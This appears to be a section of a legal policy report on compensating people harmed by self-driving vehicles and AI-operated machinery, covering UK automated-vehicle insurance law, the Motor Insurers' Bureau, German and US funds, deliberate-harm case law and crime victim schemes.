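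In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform, considered this gap. They thought it would be unfair to treat these victims worse than the victims of other uninsured vehicles, according to the law firm HF (2022), but recommended only that the government put measures in place. Parliament's 2024 amendments to Part 1 do not fill the gap. The Motor Insurers' Bureau might pay in some cases, but it usually meets drivers' unpaid liabilities, and here there may be no liable driver.

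### What the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a system for approving self-driving vehicles and supervising the companies behind them. Each approved vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for keeping it safe. This company must be "of good financial standing", so if it is liable for an accident, an insurer claiming under section 5 is more likely to recover its money from the company than from a typical car owner.

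Schedule 2 of the 2024 Act keeps the rules on altered and outdated software but changes when section 2 applies. Formal authorisation will replace the government's list. The insurer will be liable if the vehicle was "being used by an insured person", whereas the 2018 wording requires only that the vehicle was insured. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car that a thief had set in motion might therefore have to rely on the older rules on stolen cars, which require a judgment against somebody who was legally responsible.

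The 2024 Act also gives the government a way to obtain compensation for victims without a lawsuit. According to its *Explanatory Notes*, a minister will be able to issue a "redress notice" if road users suffer because a company breaks its safety obligations or a vehicle it is responsible for commits a traffic infraction. The notice can order the company to pay those road users, who can recover the money as a debt. However, the minister does not have to issue one.

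Most of this is not yet in force. *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), government guidance from March, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the remaining provisions. Two changes to criminal law already took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. One extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover its software, and the other extends the offence of fitting dangerous parts to cover installing dangerous software. An owner who makes a car unsafe may therefore face prosecution as well as a claim from the insurer.

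The permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses came into force in May 2026, but section 2 still depends on the list. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reported in February that the government had never published one. Under the pilot guidance, companies that want to run vehicles without a safety driver must get those vehicles listed and show that their insurance covers section 2 liability. Applications opened on 22 May, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

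Since 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve have offered paid rides in self-driving taxis in London, but each car still has a licensed driver on board. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the journey. A pedestrian hit by one of these taxis would therefore claim under ordinary motor law. Popa adds that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process for driverless services.

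### Hackers and blocked sensors

If a hacker alters a car's software without the owner's knowledge, section 4 does not apply, so the insurer must pay everyone who is hurt, including the owner. The insurer can then claim against the hacker, if he can be found, or against the manufacturer, if poor security made the car defective.

The law is less clear if the hacker steers the car remotely. Under the 2018 Act, a car is not driving itself while an individual controls it, so the insurer could argue that section 2 does not apply and that the hacker was a driver. The victim would then depend on the rules for stolen cars or unidentified drivers. The 2024 wording may help her, because the test is whether the car's authorised self-driving feature was engaged.

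Section 4 covers only changes to software. An owner who tapes over a camera also disables a safety feature, but the insurer cannot use section 4 against him. The insurer could still ask a court to reduce his compensation because he contributed to his own injuries. The Law Commissions point out that blocking a sensor, or disrupting it with a laser, can already be a crime if doing so is obviously dangerous.

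### Did the alteration cause the accident?

The insurer must show that the accident was a "direct result" of the alteration or missing update to refuse an insured person's claim or recover what it paid a stranger. The Act does not define the term, and proving the link may be difficult if the altered car crashed in heavy rain or if the original software might have made the same mistake. Taylor Wessing expect insurers to look for evidence in the car's data and rely heavily on software experts.

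The manufacturer often holds that data and may not want to share it, since the insurer could use it to claim against the manufacturer under section 5. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted in 2023 that manufacturers had no statutory duty to share it. According to Kennedys' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the 2024 Act allows for data to be passed to insurers but leaves the details to later regulations.

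None of this should in principle affect a pedestrian, because the insurer owes her compensation whatever caused the car to malfunction. But Taylor Wessing warn that investigations into alterations could delay payment. The pedestrian also has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, and she has even less access to the data than the insurer does. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords during the debates on the 2024 Act would have created a presumption that the car caused the collision unless someone proved otherwise (Browne Jacobson reproduce the text), but the final changes to Part 1 don't include one.

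A court would probably find that a car with forbidden software still falls under section 2. An insurer might argue that it doesn't, because the owner's car in the example could safely drive itself only on motorways, so arguably somebody did need to monitor it in town. But section 4 lets insurers recover what they pay strangers after a prohibited alteration, which would make little sense if the alteration meant that they never had to pay.

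Insurers may have a better argument when a policy limits the purposes for which the vehicle can be used. The 2018 Act treats a vehicle as insured if a suitable policy covers its use on the road, so an insurer could try the argument that succeeded for ordinary cars in *RoadPeace*. The ban on limiting liability might defeat that argument for self-driving cars.

### Applying the rule to the gate

Suppose Parliament passed a similar law, with compulsory insurance, for AI agents that operate machinery near the public. The gate firm's insurer would have to pay the passer-by in full and could recover at most £50,000 from the firm. If the developer was also liable to her, for example because the agent was defective, the insurer could claim the rest from the developer.

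The result would be different if the gate had injured someone covered by the firm's policy. A director who had switched approval off herself, knowing the policy prohibited this, could receive nothing. A covered employee who did not know about the prohibition would still receive compensation. The law would also have to specify whose knowledge counts as the firm's, since the 2018 rules seem to have been written with private motorists in mind.

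The rule on updates would suit a firm that downloads a model and ignores an important security fix. It would have less effect where the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer installs the updates.

However, copying the 2018 Act too closely would leave the passer-by unprotected. Section 2 applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The gate agent would probably never have been on an equivalent list, because a person was supposed to approve every command and the firm made it autonomous by breaking the rules. To protect the passer-by, the law would have to cover any agent operating machinery without human approval, whether or not anyone had authorised it.

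The law would also need a broader definition of a forbidden change, because switching off approval in a settings menu may not count as altering the software. If it doesn't, the insurer would still have to pay the passer-by but could not use section 4 to recover the money from the firm.

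## How do bureaus for uninsured drivers work?

A motor insurers' bureau compensates people hurt by uninsured or unidentified drivers. It pays roughly what the driver's insurer would have paid, then tries to recover the money from the driver. Motor insurers fund the bureau and pass the cost on to their customers. Every EU country must have such a body, and Britain has had one since 1946. Most American states rely instead on motorists to buy cover for their own injuries, which leaves out many people who don't own a car.

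Compulsory insurance can't protect every victim, because some people ignore the law or misunderstand their policies. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) estimated in January 2025 that 300,000 uninsured vehicles are on UK roads on an average day. Some victims never learn who hit them, so they cannot find the insurer. Sometimes the driver and the insurer are known, but the insurer has a legal ground for refusing to pay.

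### The British bureau and its agreements

Britain made motor insurance compulsory in 1930, and in 1937 a government committee recommended a central fund for the victims who still went unpaid. On 31 December 1945, the Minister of War Transport and the motor insurers signed an agreement to create the Motor Insurers' Bureau. It became a company in 1946 and is not-for-profit, according to MIB (2025). Insurers must become members before they can sell motor insurance in the UK.

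The bureau's duty to pay comes from contracts with the government. Victims are not parties to these contracts, so in theory they could have been unable to enforce them. The Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Gurtner v Circuit* (1968) by accepting that the minister could ask a court to make the bureau keep its promise, and the bureau has not usually objected that victims are not parties.

MIB's *How we're run* lists the agreements. The latest ones for Great Britain are the Uninsured Drivers' Agreement of 2015, amended in 2017, and the Untraced Drivers' Agreement of 2017.

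Under the uninsured agreement, MIB (2015), the claimant needs a court judgment against the driver for a liability that the law required the driver to insure. If the driver has not paid in full within seven days, the bureau must pay, whatever the driver's reason. Pedestrians, cyclists, other motorists and most passengers can all claim. There is no cap on compensation for injury. The main exclusions are:

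- passengers who chose to travel in a vehicle that they knew, or had reason to believe, was stolen or uninsured
- accidents involving vehicles that the law exempts from insurance, such as police cars, unless somebody insured them anyway (the public body is expected to pay)
- losses that the victim can recover elsewhere, for example from her own insurer
- property damage above a fixed total for each accident, which was £1.2 million when the 2017 amendment took effect.

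MIB's *Supplementary Uninsured Agreement* (2017) removed two further exclusions, one for terrorism and one for damage to a vehicle whose owner knew, or had reason to believe, that it was uninsured.

The bureau covers only liabilities that the law requires drivers to insure, so a change in the insurance rules can change who is entitled to a payment. In its *Business Plan 2026*, MIB asks the government to create a legal category of e-scooters that would not need insurance. Unless the agreements changed too, a pedestrian hit by one of these scooters would apparently have no claim on the bureau.

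### From accident to payment when the driver is known

Suppose a driver carelessly hits the passer-by from the gate case with an ordinary van. Her losses are again £400,000, and the driver has £50,000 and no insurance.

Under the MIB's guidance notes, she should take the driver's name and the van's registration number, tell the police if necessary, and search the national database of motor policies. If the database lists an insurer, she claims from that company. If not, she sends the bureau a claim form with her evidence.

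The bureau then asks the victim to sign a form that transfers her rights against the driver to the bureau once it pays. It will not settle her claim without this form. The bureau often agrees a sum with her to avoid the cost of a trial, although it is strictly obliged only to pay a judgment.

If they cannot agree, she sues the driver and normally names the bureau as a second defendant from the start. The bureau can require her to sue anyone else who may be liable, such as the driver's employer, but must first promise to cover her reasonable costs. She still has to prove that the driver was negligent. If the van hit her because of an unforeseeable mechanical failure, for example, she may have no claim against the driver and so none against the bureau.

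If she wins and the driver doesn't pay, the bureau pays her £400,000. It can then pursue the driver for the whole sum, but will collect no more than £50,000.

### From accident to payment when the driver is untraced

If the van drives away and nobody notes its number, the passer-by has nobody to sue. Under the untraced agreement (MIB, 2017), the bureau, rather than a court, then investigates the claim.

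The victim submits a claim form within the time limit that would apply to a lawsuit. If the bureau reasonably asks, she must report the accident to the police and give an interview. The bureau investigates at its own expense and decides whether the unknown driver would probably have been liable. If so, it works out what a court would have awarded her, deducting for any carelessness of her own. It must send her its evidence and reasons.

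If the claimant accepts the bureau's offer, the bureau must pay within 14 days. While it is still working out the total, it can make an interim payment if a court would have done so. For a child, or an adult who cannot manage the claim, an independent arbitrator must approve the award.

The bureau is both the investigator and the body that would have to pay, so the right of appeal matters a good deal. A claimant has six weeks to ask for an arbitrator, whom the government appoints from a panel of senior barristers. The arbitrator can order further investigation, hold a hearing and replace the bureau's decision.

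According to MIB's *Untraced Notes for Guidance*, the bureau handles a victim's claim under the uninsured procedure if the evidence shows that a named person was driving an identified vehicle, even if nobody knows where that person is. If the driver gave a false name, the bureau uses the untraced procedure.

### When a policy exists but does not pay

A victim may find an insurer on the database and still meet a refusal. In Great Britain, the bill usually passes down the following order:

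1. An insurer whose policy covers both the driver and the journey pays under the policy.
2. If the policy does not cover the driver, or the policyholder obtained it by lying, the insurer normally still has to pay the victim's judgment under section 151 of the Road Traffic Act.
3. If section 151 does not help, for example because the policy did not cover the purpose of the journey, the insurer usually handles the claim as the bureau's agent and bears the cost itself.
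4. If there is no insurer to do this, the bureau pays out of money collected from all its members.

The company in the third position is an "Article 75 insurer", named after a clause in the bureau's rules. DAC Beachcroft advise victims to add such an insurer to the lawsuit as the bureau's agent. This role affects what the victim can recover, because an agent can use the exclusions in the bureau's agreement. Keoghs' *Motor insurance update* gives an example from before 2017, when an insurer acting for the bureau could refuse to pay for damage to the victim's car if that car was also uninsured.

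If the insurer is insolvent, the victim must first try the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which protects customers of failed financial firms. The bureau pays any judgment the scheme leaves unpaid and then seeks the money from the scheme.

An insurer can also avoid paying when the driver is unknown. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria* (2019), a woman knew which car had hit her and which company had insured it, but not who had been driving. She tried to sue the driver as an unnamed person so that the insurer would have to pay the judgment. The UK Supreme Court did not allow this because the lawsuit could not be delivered to a driver nobody could identify, so her remedy was to claim from the bureau.

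### *Colley* and the insurer that cancelled its policy

In *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2022), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a victim who seemed to have no source of compensation. In March 2015, Daniel Colley suffered catastrophic injuries as a passenger in a car driven by Dylan Shuker. Shuker's father had taken out the insurance, but had wrongly told the insurer that he was the registered keeper and that only he and his partner would drive the car.

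More than a year after the accident, the insurer used these false statements to obtain a declaration under the old version of section 152, which released it from paying Colley. He could not claim under the uninsured drivers' agreement either, because he had known that Shuker had no insurance. A judge dismissed his claim against the insurer because an EU directive does not bind a private company.

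Colley therefore relied on the directive against the bureau, which accepted that it counted as part of the state for this purpose. Article 10 requires a compensation body to pay for injuries caused by an unidentified vehicle or one "for which the insurance obligation provided for in Article 3 has not been satisfied". The parties disagreed about whether these words covered a vehicle that had a policy on the day of the accident which the insurer later cancelled.

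The bureau argued that the obligation had been met because a policy existed when the car crashed. It noted that the European Commission had proposed treating a vehicle as uninsured whenever the law let its insurer refuse to pay, but that the governments left this out of the final text. The bureau also relied on *Csonka*, a Hungarian case in which the EU's Court of Justice had held that Article 3 did not require states to guarantee the solvency of motor insurers.

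The Court of Appeal rejected these arguments. EU case law uses the term "uninsured" on the assumption that any existing policy will pay the victim. British law let the insurer avoid paying, so that assumption failed and the insurance that Article 3 required was missing. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith found no gap "into which Mr Colley may fall", because the bureau's duty was as wide as the state's duty to ensure cover. The bureau therefore had to make up the difference.

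Colley knew only that the *driver* was uninsured, which did not defeat his claim under EU law. The directive lets a bureau exclude a passenger who knew that the *vehicle* was uninsured. The bureau dropped its appeal on this point shortly before the hearing.

The decision has less effect in Britain today. Since the 2019 change to section 152, the insurer would normally have to pay a passenger in Colley's position, and Parliament has largely stopped claimants from relying on EU law for newer accidents. But *Colley* is still a good example of how a fund can fail victims if its rules assume that an insurer will pay whenever a policy exists.

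### Where the money comes from

The bureau charges its member insurers a levy each year. Independent actuaries estimate what it will spend on claims and running costs, and each insurer's share depends on the amount and type of motor insurance it sells. If an insurer fails to pay its share, the bureau can collect the debt from the other insurers.

MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts* and the business plan for 2026 give these figures:

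| | 2024 result | 2026 budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| Levy | £506.6 million | £533.1 million |
| Claims payments | More than £400 million | £456.3 million |
| Recoveries | £17.8 million | £18 million |
| New claims about uninsured drivers | 8,206 | – |
| New claims about hit-and-run drivers | 14,712 | – |

The bureau settled more than 34,000 victims' claims in 2024. Almost two-thirds of the year's new claims involved hit-and-run drivers, so a fund that required victims to name the driver would have rejected most of those claims.

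The bureau assesses every settled claim for possible recovery and often agrees instalments with the driver, but this recourse produces little money, and the levy pays for nearly everything. Recoveries in the 2026 budget are about 4 percent of claims payments, and not all of that comes from drivers. The 2024 figure also includes money from foreign bureaus for accidents that vehicles from their countries caused in the UK.

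The bureau does not hold enough money to pay all its known and expected claims. At the end of 2024, it valued them at almost £3 billion but had £236 million in investments. Future levies will largely fund the annual payments that some seriously injured people receive for life. Relying on future levies is safe as long as Britain has a large motor insurance market, which took £22 billion in premiums in 2024. A new fund for a small or declining industry would need bigger reserves.

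### What EU law requires

Article 10 of Directive 2009/103/EC sets minimum requirements, which countries can exceed. The compensation body must compensate victims at least up to the amount the vehicle should have been insured for. Victims can apply to it directly, and it cannot make them prove that the driver is unable or unwilling to pay.

Countries may limit or exclude compensation for property damage by an unidentified vehicle because of the risk of fraud. For example, a motorist who has hit a wall could easily blame a car that nobody else saw. But if the compensation body has paid for a significant injury from the same accident, it must also cover the property damage, apart from an excess of up to €500.

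The EU dealt with the problem in *Csonka* through a 2021 amendment that requires each country to have a body that compensates accident victims when the motor insurer is insolvent.

### Germany's fund

In Germany, section 12 of the *Pflichtversicherungsgesetz*, the compulsory insurance act, gives victims a claim against a compensation fund. An association of insurers called Verkehrsopferhilfe ("help for traffic victims") runs the fund. It pays if the vehicle is unidentified or uninsured, or if the insurer may refuse to pay because the driver caused the harm on purpose. The association also protects victims when the insurer is insolvent.

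Motor insurers finance the German fund according to the number and type of vehicles they cover, so policyholders bear the cost, much as they do in Britain. The fund takes over the victim's rights and can claim against the driver. It is a last resort, so it does not pay for losses already covered by social insurance or by an employer that continues the victim's wages. Taxpayers, workers and employers therefore bear part of the cost of uninsured driving.

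The German system helps victims in two ways. The keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes even if nobody drove carelessly, so a victim who cannot prove negligence may still have a claim for the fund to pay. German insurers also remain liable to victims for a month after they notify the authorities that a policy has ended, so the fund has fewer accidents to cover.

German law has been less generous to hit-and-run victims. Section 12 has allowed them compensation for pain and suffering only when the injury was so severe that refusing payment would be grossly unfair. A person with a broken wrist might recover her medical costs and lost earnings from the fund but nothing for the pain.

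### Uninsured motorist cover in the United States

Nearly every American state makes drivers buy liability insurance, but roughly one driver in seven has none. Most states have no general bureau to compensate the victims of uninsured drivers. Motorists instead buy "uninsured motorist" cover as part of their own policies. About 20 states require it, and in many of the others insurers must offer it but customers may decline.

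Uninsured motorist cover pays for injuries that an uninsured driver is legally responsible for. It normally protects the policyholder, relatives who live with her, and anyone riding in the insured car. The policyholder and those relatives are usually covered on foot too. Many policies also cover hit-and-run accidents, but to prevent fraud, some pay only if the other vehicle touched the victim or her car.

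The victim claims from her own insurer, which may argue that the uninsured driver was not at fault or that her injuries are less serious than she says. The insurer pays only up to the limit she bought, which is often as low as $25,000. After paying, it can usually seek repayment from the driver.

Under this system, people pay to protect themselves and their households. Drivers don't have to subsidise strangers, but the strangers may get nothing. If the passer-by lived alone in a typical American state and had no car, an uninsured driver could leave her with only her health insurance and a judgment he could not pay. She would be in the same position if he had driven off.

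A few US states have funds for injured people who have no car insurance policy in their household. In New York, the insurer-funded Motor Vehicle Accident Indemnification Corporation compensates such pedestrians, but it generally pays no more than $25,000 for one person's injuries, plus limited medical and wage benefits. The British bureau would pay their full loss.

### Criticisms of the British bureau

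**Delay.** The average time to settle a claim fell from 320 days at the start of 2024 to 271 by the end. The bureau reports that it cut a further 40 days in 2025, and MIB's 2026 update, *Accelerating to Zero*, reports a reduction of 13 days over the past year. But the average includes many small claims, and Colley waited seven years for a ruling on who had to compensate him. The bureau can reply that interim payments and early rehabilitation help seriously injured people while they wait, and that 80 percent of those it surveyed rated its service nine or ten out of ten. Still, victims get little for a long wait under the untraced agreement, because interest on compensation for pain and suffering starts only with the award or three years after the accident, whichever comes first.

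**Limits on property claims.** A victim of an unidentified vehicle can claim for property damage only if the bureau has also paid somebody for a significant injury in the same accident. A significant injury is one that causes death or requires at least two nights in hospital or at least three outpatient sessions. The victim must also bear the first £400 of the damage, known as the excess. Before 2017, the injury threshold was four consecutive days of inpatient care and the excess was £300, according to the Law Gazette. MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement* defends the higher excess as within the EU's €500 limit. Preventing fraud seems a reasonable ground for these limits when a car is scratched and there are no witnesses, but a weaker one when reliable video shows a van destroying somebody's parked car and driving away.

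The solicitor Nick Bevan has long argued that the British agreements gave victims less than EU law required. New Law Journal's *Victims of uninsured drivers deserve better* (2015) reports his view that the 2015 agreement contained "two blatantly unlawful exclusions of liability", although he welcomed the removal of many procedural traps. Bevan (2017) acknowledged that the new agreement on untraced drivers had dropped some unlawful terms, but thought its rule on passengers still failed the EU test. The EU directive excludes passengers who "knew" that the vehicle was uninsured, while the British agreements also exclude those who "had reason to believe" it was.

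In its guidance, the bureau interprets these words narrowly, following the House of Lords in *White v White* (2001). A passenger who carelessly failed to ask about insurance can still claim, but not one who suspected the driver was uninsured and deliberately avoided asking. The bureau has to prove what the passenger knew, but the agreement presumes knowledge in some cases, such as when she knew that the driver was disqualified.

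Even on this narrow reading, the rule treats similar passengers differently. Suppose two people each accept a lift from a friend they know is uninsured. If the first friend is driving a car that his mother has insured for herself, her insurer must normally pay the injured passenger under section 151. If nobody has insured the second friend's car, the bureau can refuse to pay. Both passengers took the same risk, but their compensation depends on whether someone else bought a policy. The rule does not affect pedestrians, who did not choose to get into the car.

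MIB accepts that policyholders bear the cost of its levy, which in 2024 was about 2.3 percent of British motor premiums, or roughly £14 on a £600 policy if spread evenly. Its *2025 Business Plan* argues that removing uninsured drivers from the road reduces premiums for "the honest majority". MIB helps the police seize uninsured vehicles and has asked the government to raise the fixed penalty for driving uninsured from £300 to £1,200. Claims about uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 a year in 2004 to around 9,000, but MIB says progress has levelled off in recent years.

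The strongest reply to the complaint is that, without the bureau, a few victims would bear enormous losses so that millions of motorists could save a few pounds each. The bureau also protects the motorists who pay for it, since any of them could be hit by an uninsured driver.

The complaint is stronger if a manufacturer caused the accident. The bureau wants the government to ensure that victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles are compensated, and to let the bureau recover the cost from the manufacturer when a fault in the vehicle is to blame. Otherwise, it argues, ordinary motorists would pay for failures of technology they neither made nor used.

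## Should a fund or insurer pay when the user meant to do harm?

Many of the worst breaches of deployment conditions are deliberate crimes, and insurance does not normally cover harm that the policyholder intended. But paying the victim need not help the criminal. Since a court ruling in 1964, Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau has had to compensate people whom uninsured drivers injured on purpose. Victims of other deliberate harm often depend on a state scheme for victims of violent crime, which may pay far less than a court would award and pays nothing for most fraud.

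### The case for refusing to pay

In *Beresford v Royal Insurance* (1938), the House of Lords refused to let the estate of a man who had killed himself collect on his life insurance. Suicide was then a crime. Later judges and insurers have drawn three arguments from this and similar cases: nobody may profit from his own wrong, an intended loss is not a risk, and cover would encourage crime. They are persuasive when the wrongdoer wants the money for himself, but less so when it goes to the person he hurt.

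An arsonist who could claim for the house he burned down would profit from his crime, but a victim compensated for a crushed leg has done nothing wrong and makes no profit. The payment does benefit the wrongdoer indirectly, because it clears a debt he would otherwise owe the victim. Recourse removes that benefit by making him owe the money to whoever paid. *Validity and Effect of Exclusion Clauses Against Third Parties in Motor Insurance* (Channon, 2017) quotes an 1892 life insurance case in which a judge said the rule against profiting from crime should bar the criminal "and all claiming under her", but not people with independent rights.

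The argument about risk is about what the insurer promised. Lord Atkin said in *Beresford* that an insurer has not agreed to pay for a loss the policyholder causes on purpose. Insurers set premiums for events their customers do not control, and the calculation is useless if a customer can cause the loss whenever he likes. For the victim, however, an attack is as much a matter of chance as an accident. An insurer with millions of customers can also estimate how many of them will use a car as a weapon in a given year. In any case, Parliament can require insurers to cover deliberate harm.

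Whether cover encourages crime depends on the crime. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), Lord Justice Diplock said a court must weigh the gravity of the act, and how far payment would encourage it, against the social harm of refusing. Someone willing to go to prison for running a person over is unlikely to be deterred by the chance that the victim will go unpaid. The concern is stronger for a business that hurts people for gain, since insurance would make the crime cheaper if the insurer could not recover the money from the business. It is also stronger for staged attacks in which the "victim" is an accomplice. Channon argues that treating deliberate damage as an "accident" would raise premiums and encourage this kind of fraud. That is a good reason to investigate claims and reject those made by accomplices, but few people would agree to be seriously injured.

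### Two drivers who meant to injure

In *Hardy*, a security officer stopped to check a van, and the driver drove off, dragging the officer along. The driver had no insurance, and a court convicted him of maliciously inflicting grievous bodily harm. The bureau, which pays only for liabilities that drivers must insure, argued that the law could not require anyone to insure against his own deliberate crime.

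The Court of Appeal ruled against the bureau. Lord Denning said that a compulsory policy had to cover any use of the vehicle, "be it a murderous use or a playful use". The victim could have claimed on such a policy even though the driver could not. The bureau therefore had to pay the officer, and motorists covered the cost through their premiums, less anything the bureau could recover from the driver.

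Twenty years later the bureau tried to have *Hardy* overruled. In *Gardner v Moore* (1984), an uninsured driver had deliberately driven at a pedestrian on the pavement and seriously injured him. The House of Lords unanimously dismissed the bureau's appeal, so the bureau again had to pay. Lord Hailsham accepted that a wrongdoer cannot gain from his own wrong, but held that this rule does not affect a third party "whose claim is not through that of the wrongdoer".

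### The passenger in the hotel car park

The next victim's claim failed because of Lord Hailsham's qualification. In October 1995, Jean Charlton was sitting in the back of a stationary car outside a Bournemouth hotel when Sheridan Fisher deliberately reversed into it, injuring her. Fisher pleaded guilty to criminal damage, though there was no evidence that he had meant to injure anyone. Unlike the drivers in *Hardy* and *Gardner*, he had insurance.

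In *Churchill Insurance v Charlton* (2001), usually called *Charlton v Fisher*, the Court of Appeal nevertheless let the insurer refuse to pay. The hotel car park was not a "road", so the compulsory insurance rules did not apply and Charlton had no claim on either the insurer under section 151 or the bureau. She could reach the insurance money only by taking over Fisher's own rights under the policy. He had no such rights because he had committed a deliberate crime. She still had a judgment against Fisher himself, but could recover only what he could afford to pay.

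Lord Justice Laws attributed the result to a conflict between two public policies. The common law does not let people gain from their own wrongs, while Parliament wanted to protect the victims of careless and criminal drivers "so far as money can do it". Parliament's policy prevails where legislation gives the victim her own rights. Since 2000, compulsory motor insurance has also applied in "other public places", which would probably include a hotel car park, so someone in Charlton's position might well be paid today. But a person injured by an AI-operated gate is still in the position Charlton was in then.

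### The car in the department store

In December 2008, James Williams, who was severely depressed, drove at very high speed into a department store in Bristol. He caused more than £200,000 of damage. The property insurer paid for the repairs and then tried to recover the money from Williams's motor insurer, EUI, whose policy excluded loss from any "deliberate act caused by you".

The High Court found for the property insurer in *Bristol Alliance Ltd v Williams & Anor* (2011), but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *EUI v Bristol Alliance* (2012). Section 151 makes a motor insurer pay only if the policy's terms cover the driver's liability, and Williams's policy did not cover his liability for the deliberate crash, so he was an uninsured driver for that crash. The property insurer could not claim from the bureau, because the bureau's agreement excludes claims by insurers seeking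 to recover what they have paid their own customers. The property insurer therefore bore the loss.

According to Law Gazette's *Compulsory insurance against third party risks*, EUI would have had to pay under the bureau's scheme if the owner had not claimed on its own property policy. EUI would also have had to pay under the scheme if Williams had hit a pedestrian. The High Court pointed out that motor insurers therefore often have no reason to plead that a crash was deliberate.

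The solicitor Nick Bevan argues in *Bulletin 108* (2012) that the decision was wrong because the Court of Appeal disregarded *Ruiz Bernáldez*, the European case about the drunk driver, which held that insurers cannot rely on contract terms against victims. He adds that Williams could not have bought insurance for a deliberate crash. According to Mondaq's *EUI Ltd v Bristol Alliance Ltd Partnership* (2012), the court reasoned that the Road Traffic Act and the bureau together give victims the protection that EU law requires. That reasoning depends entirely on the bureau, so an AI law that let insurers exclude deliberate harm without creating an equivalent body would leave the victim with little more than a claim against the criminal.

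### Why Germany uses a fund

Germany's guarantee fund pays when a motor insurer refuses because the driver caused the harm on purpose. Under the law in force before April 2024, set out in Verkehrsopferhilfe's *§ 12 PflVG* (2023), it covered deliberate harm even if nobody had identified the vehicle. Under a similar rule in Austria, the insurers' association compensates the victim, according to JUSLINE's *§ 4 VOEG Entschädigung bei Ausfall eines Haftpflichtversicherers* (2023).

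An attack in Münster on 7 April 2018 tested the German arrangement. A man drove a van into the terraces of a restaurant, killed four people, injured another twenty and then killed himself. The van's insurer refused to pay because he had acted intentionally. The law on compensating victims of violence then excluded attacks with motor vehicles, so the victims were supposed to claim from the motor fund. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia thought this would be unduly hard on them and used a special power to give them pensions, funeral payments and other benefits. It had spent €332,001.60 by the time it sued the fund to get the money back.

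Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in *Begriff der Versorgungsbezüge im Rahmen der Härtefallleistung nach dem Opferentschädigungsgesetz* (2023). It held that the motor fund, as a last resort, owed nothing for losses the state's benefits had already covered. The court reasoned that the state has a monopoly on fighting crime and accepts responsibility for victims when it fails to protect them, so it had more reason than the fund to bear the loss. Taxpayers therefore paid for the benefits. The legislature had already changed the general rule by then, and the scheme for victims of violence has covered attacks with vehicles since June 2021.

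The international rules on oil spills also let the insurer avoid paying for intended harm. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, victims can sue a tanker owner's insurer directly, and the insurer cannot use most of the defences it would have had against the owner. But it can refuse to pay if the pollution resulted from the owner's own wilful misconduct. The victims can then get compensation from an international fund, which is paid for by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. The fund can also pay if a saboteur caused the spill, but not if an act of war did.

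Moving the cost of intended harm from the insurer to a fund makes some sense. An insurer can check whether a firm trains its staff or maintains its equipment, but it has little chance of spotting the rare customer who is planning an attack. A fund spreads that cost over the whole industry. For the victim, a fund is as good as insurance only if it pays as much and as quickly.

### What crime victims' schemes pay

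Most rich countries have public schemes for victims of violent crime. The scheme for England, Wales and Scotland can pay even if the attacker is never convicted or identified, so it can help when an AI user has hidden behind a false account. The victim must report the crime to the police and normally has two years to apply. Her own criminal record can reduce the award or rule it out.

The British scheme pays between £1,000 and £250,000 for the injury itself, according to a fixed tariff, and no more than £500,000 in total. The overall cap affects few people, but the limit on lost earnings matters more. The scheme pays nothing for the first 28 weeks of lost earnings and then only the rate of statutory sick pay, roughly £120 a week. Someone who can no longer do a job that paid £30,000 a year would then receive about £6,200 a year for lost earnings.

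Other schemes are less generous. The Dutch fund pays a single sum between €1,000 and €35,000, depending on the severity of the injury. Many American states cap the total at tens of thousands of dollars, mainly for medical bills, counselling, lost wages and funerals. EU law requires "fair and appropriate" compensation for victims of violent intentional crime, but the amount does not have to match what a court would award. In 2020, the Court of Justice doubted that Italy's flat payment of €4,800 for rape was enough.

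These schemes developed around physical violence, so they fit many AI crimes badly. The British scheme requires a "crime of violence" and does not reimburse money lost to fraud or pay for a ruined reputation. It also usually does not compensate someone whose former partner has used AI to make and share sexual images of her, even if she is too distressed to work. In 2022, a public inquiry into child sexual abuse recommended extending the scheme to abuse facilitated online, but the government decided in 2025 not to change the scope. Germany extended its scheme in 2024 to cover serious psychological violence, such as severe stalking.

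Excluding fraud is easier to defend than excluding image-based abuse. Fraud is so common that compensating its victims could cost taxpayers enormous sums, and a bank is often better placed than the state to stop a suspicious payment. Losses from image-based abuse are much smaller, and the victim usually has nobody else to claim from.

### The suggestion for victims of cybercrime

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, suggested extending this system to some victims of hacking. It noted that ordinary liability law often fails these victims because they can't identify the hacker. Under its suggestion, a person who suffers serious physical injury through cybercrime could receive the same no-fault compensation as a victim of an equivalent violent crime.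 For example, a patient seriously injured when a hacker disabled her insulin pump could be compensated like a stabbing victim.

The group kept this idea separate from its proposal for a guarantee fund for uninsured technology. That makes sense, since a hacked device may be properly insured and its owner may have done nothing wrong. But the suggestion takes up only a few lines. It would give hacking victims the same low payments as other crime victims, and it would not help people who lost money or data.

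### The malicious gate case

In the malicious version of the gate case, the user means to injure the passer-by. If he owns and runs the firm, its insurer can refuse to pay for the same reason as in *Charlton*. If he is an employee, the passer-by may have a better claim. In *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), the Court of Appeal treated a doorman's deliberate punch as accidental from his employer's point of view, so the employer's insurer had to pay. The passer-by would need to show that the firm was liable for what its employee did, and the insurer might still be able to refuse to pay because human approval was missing or an AI exclusion applied.

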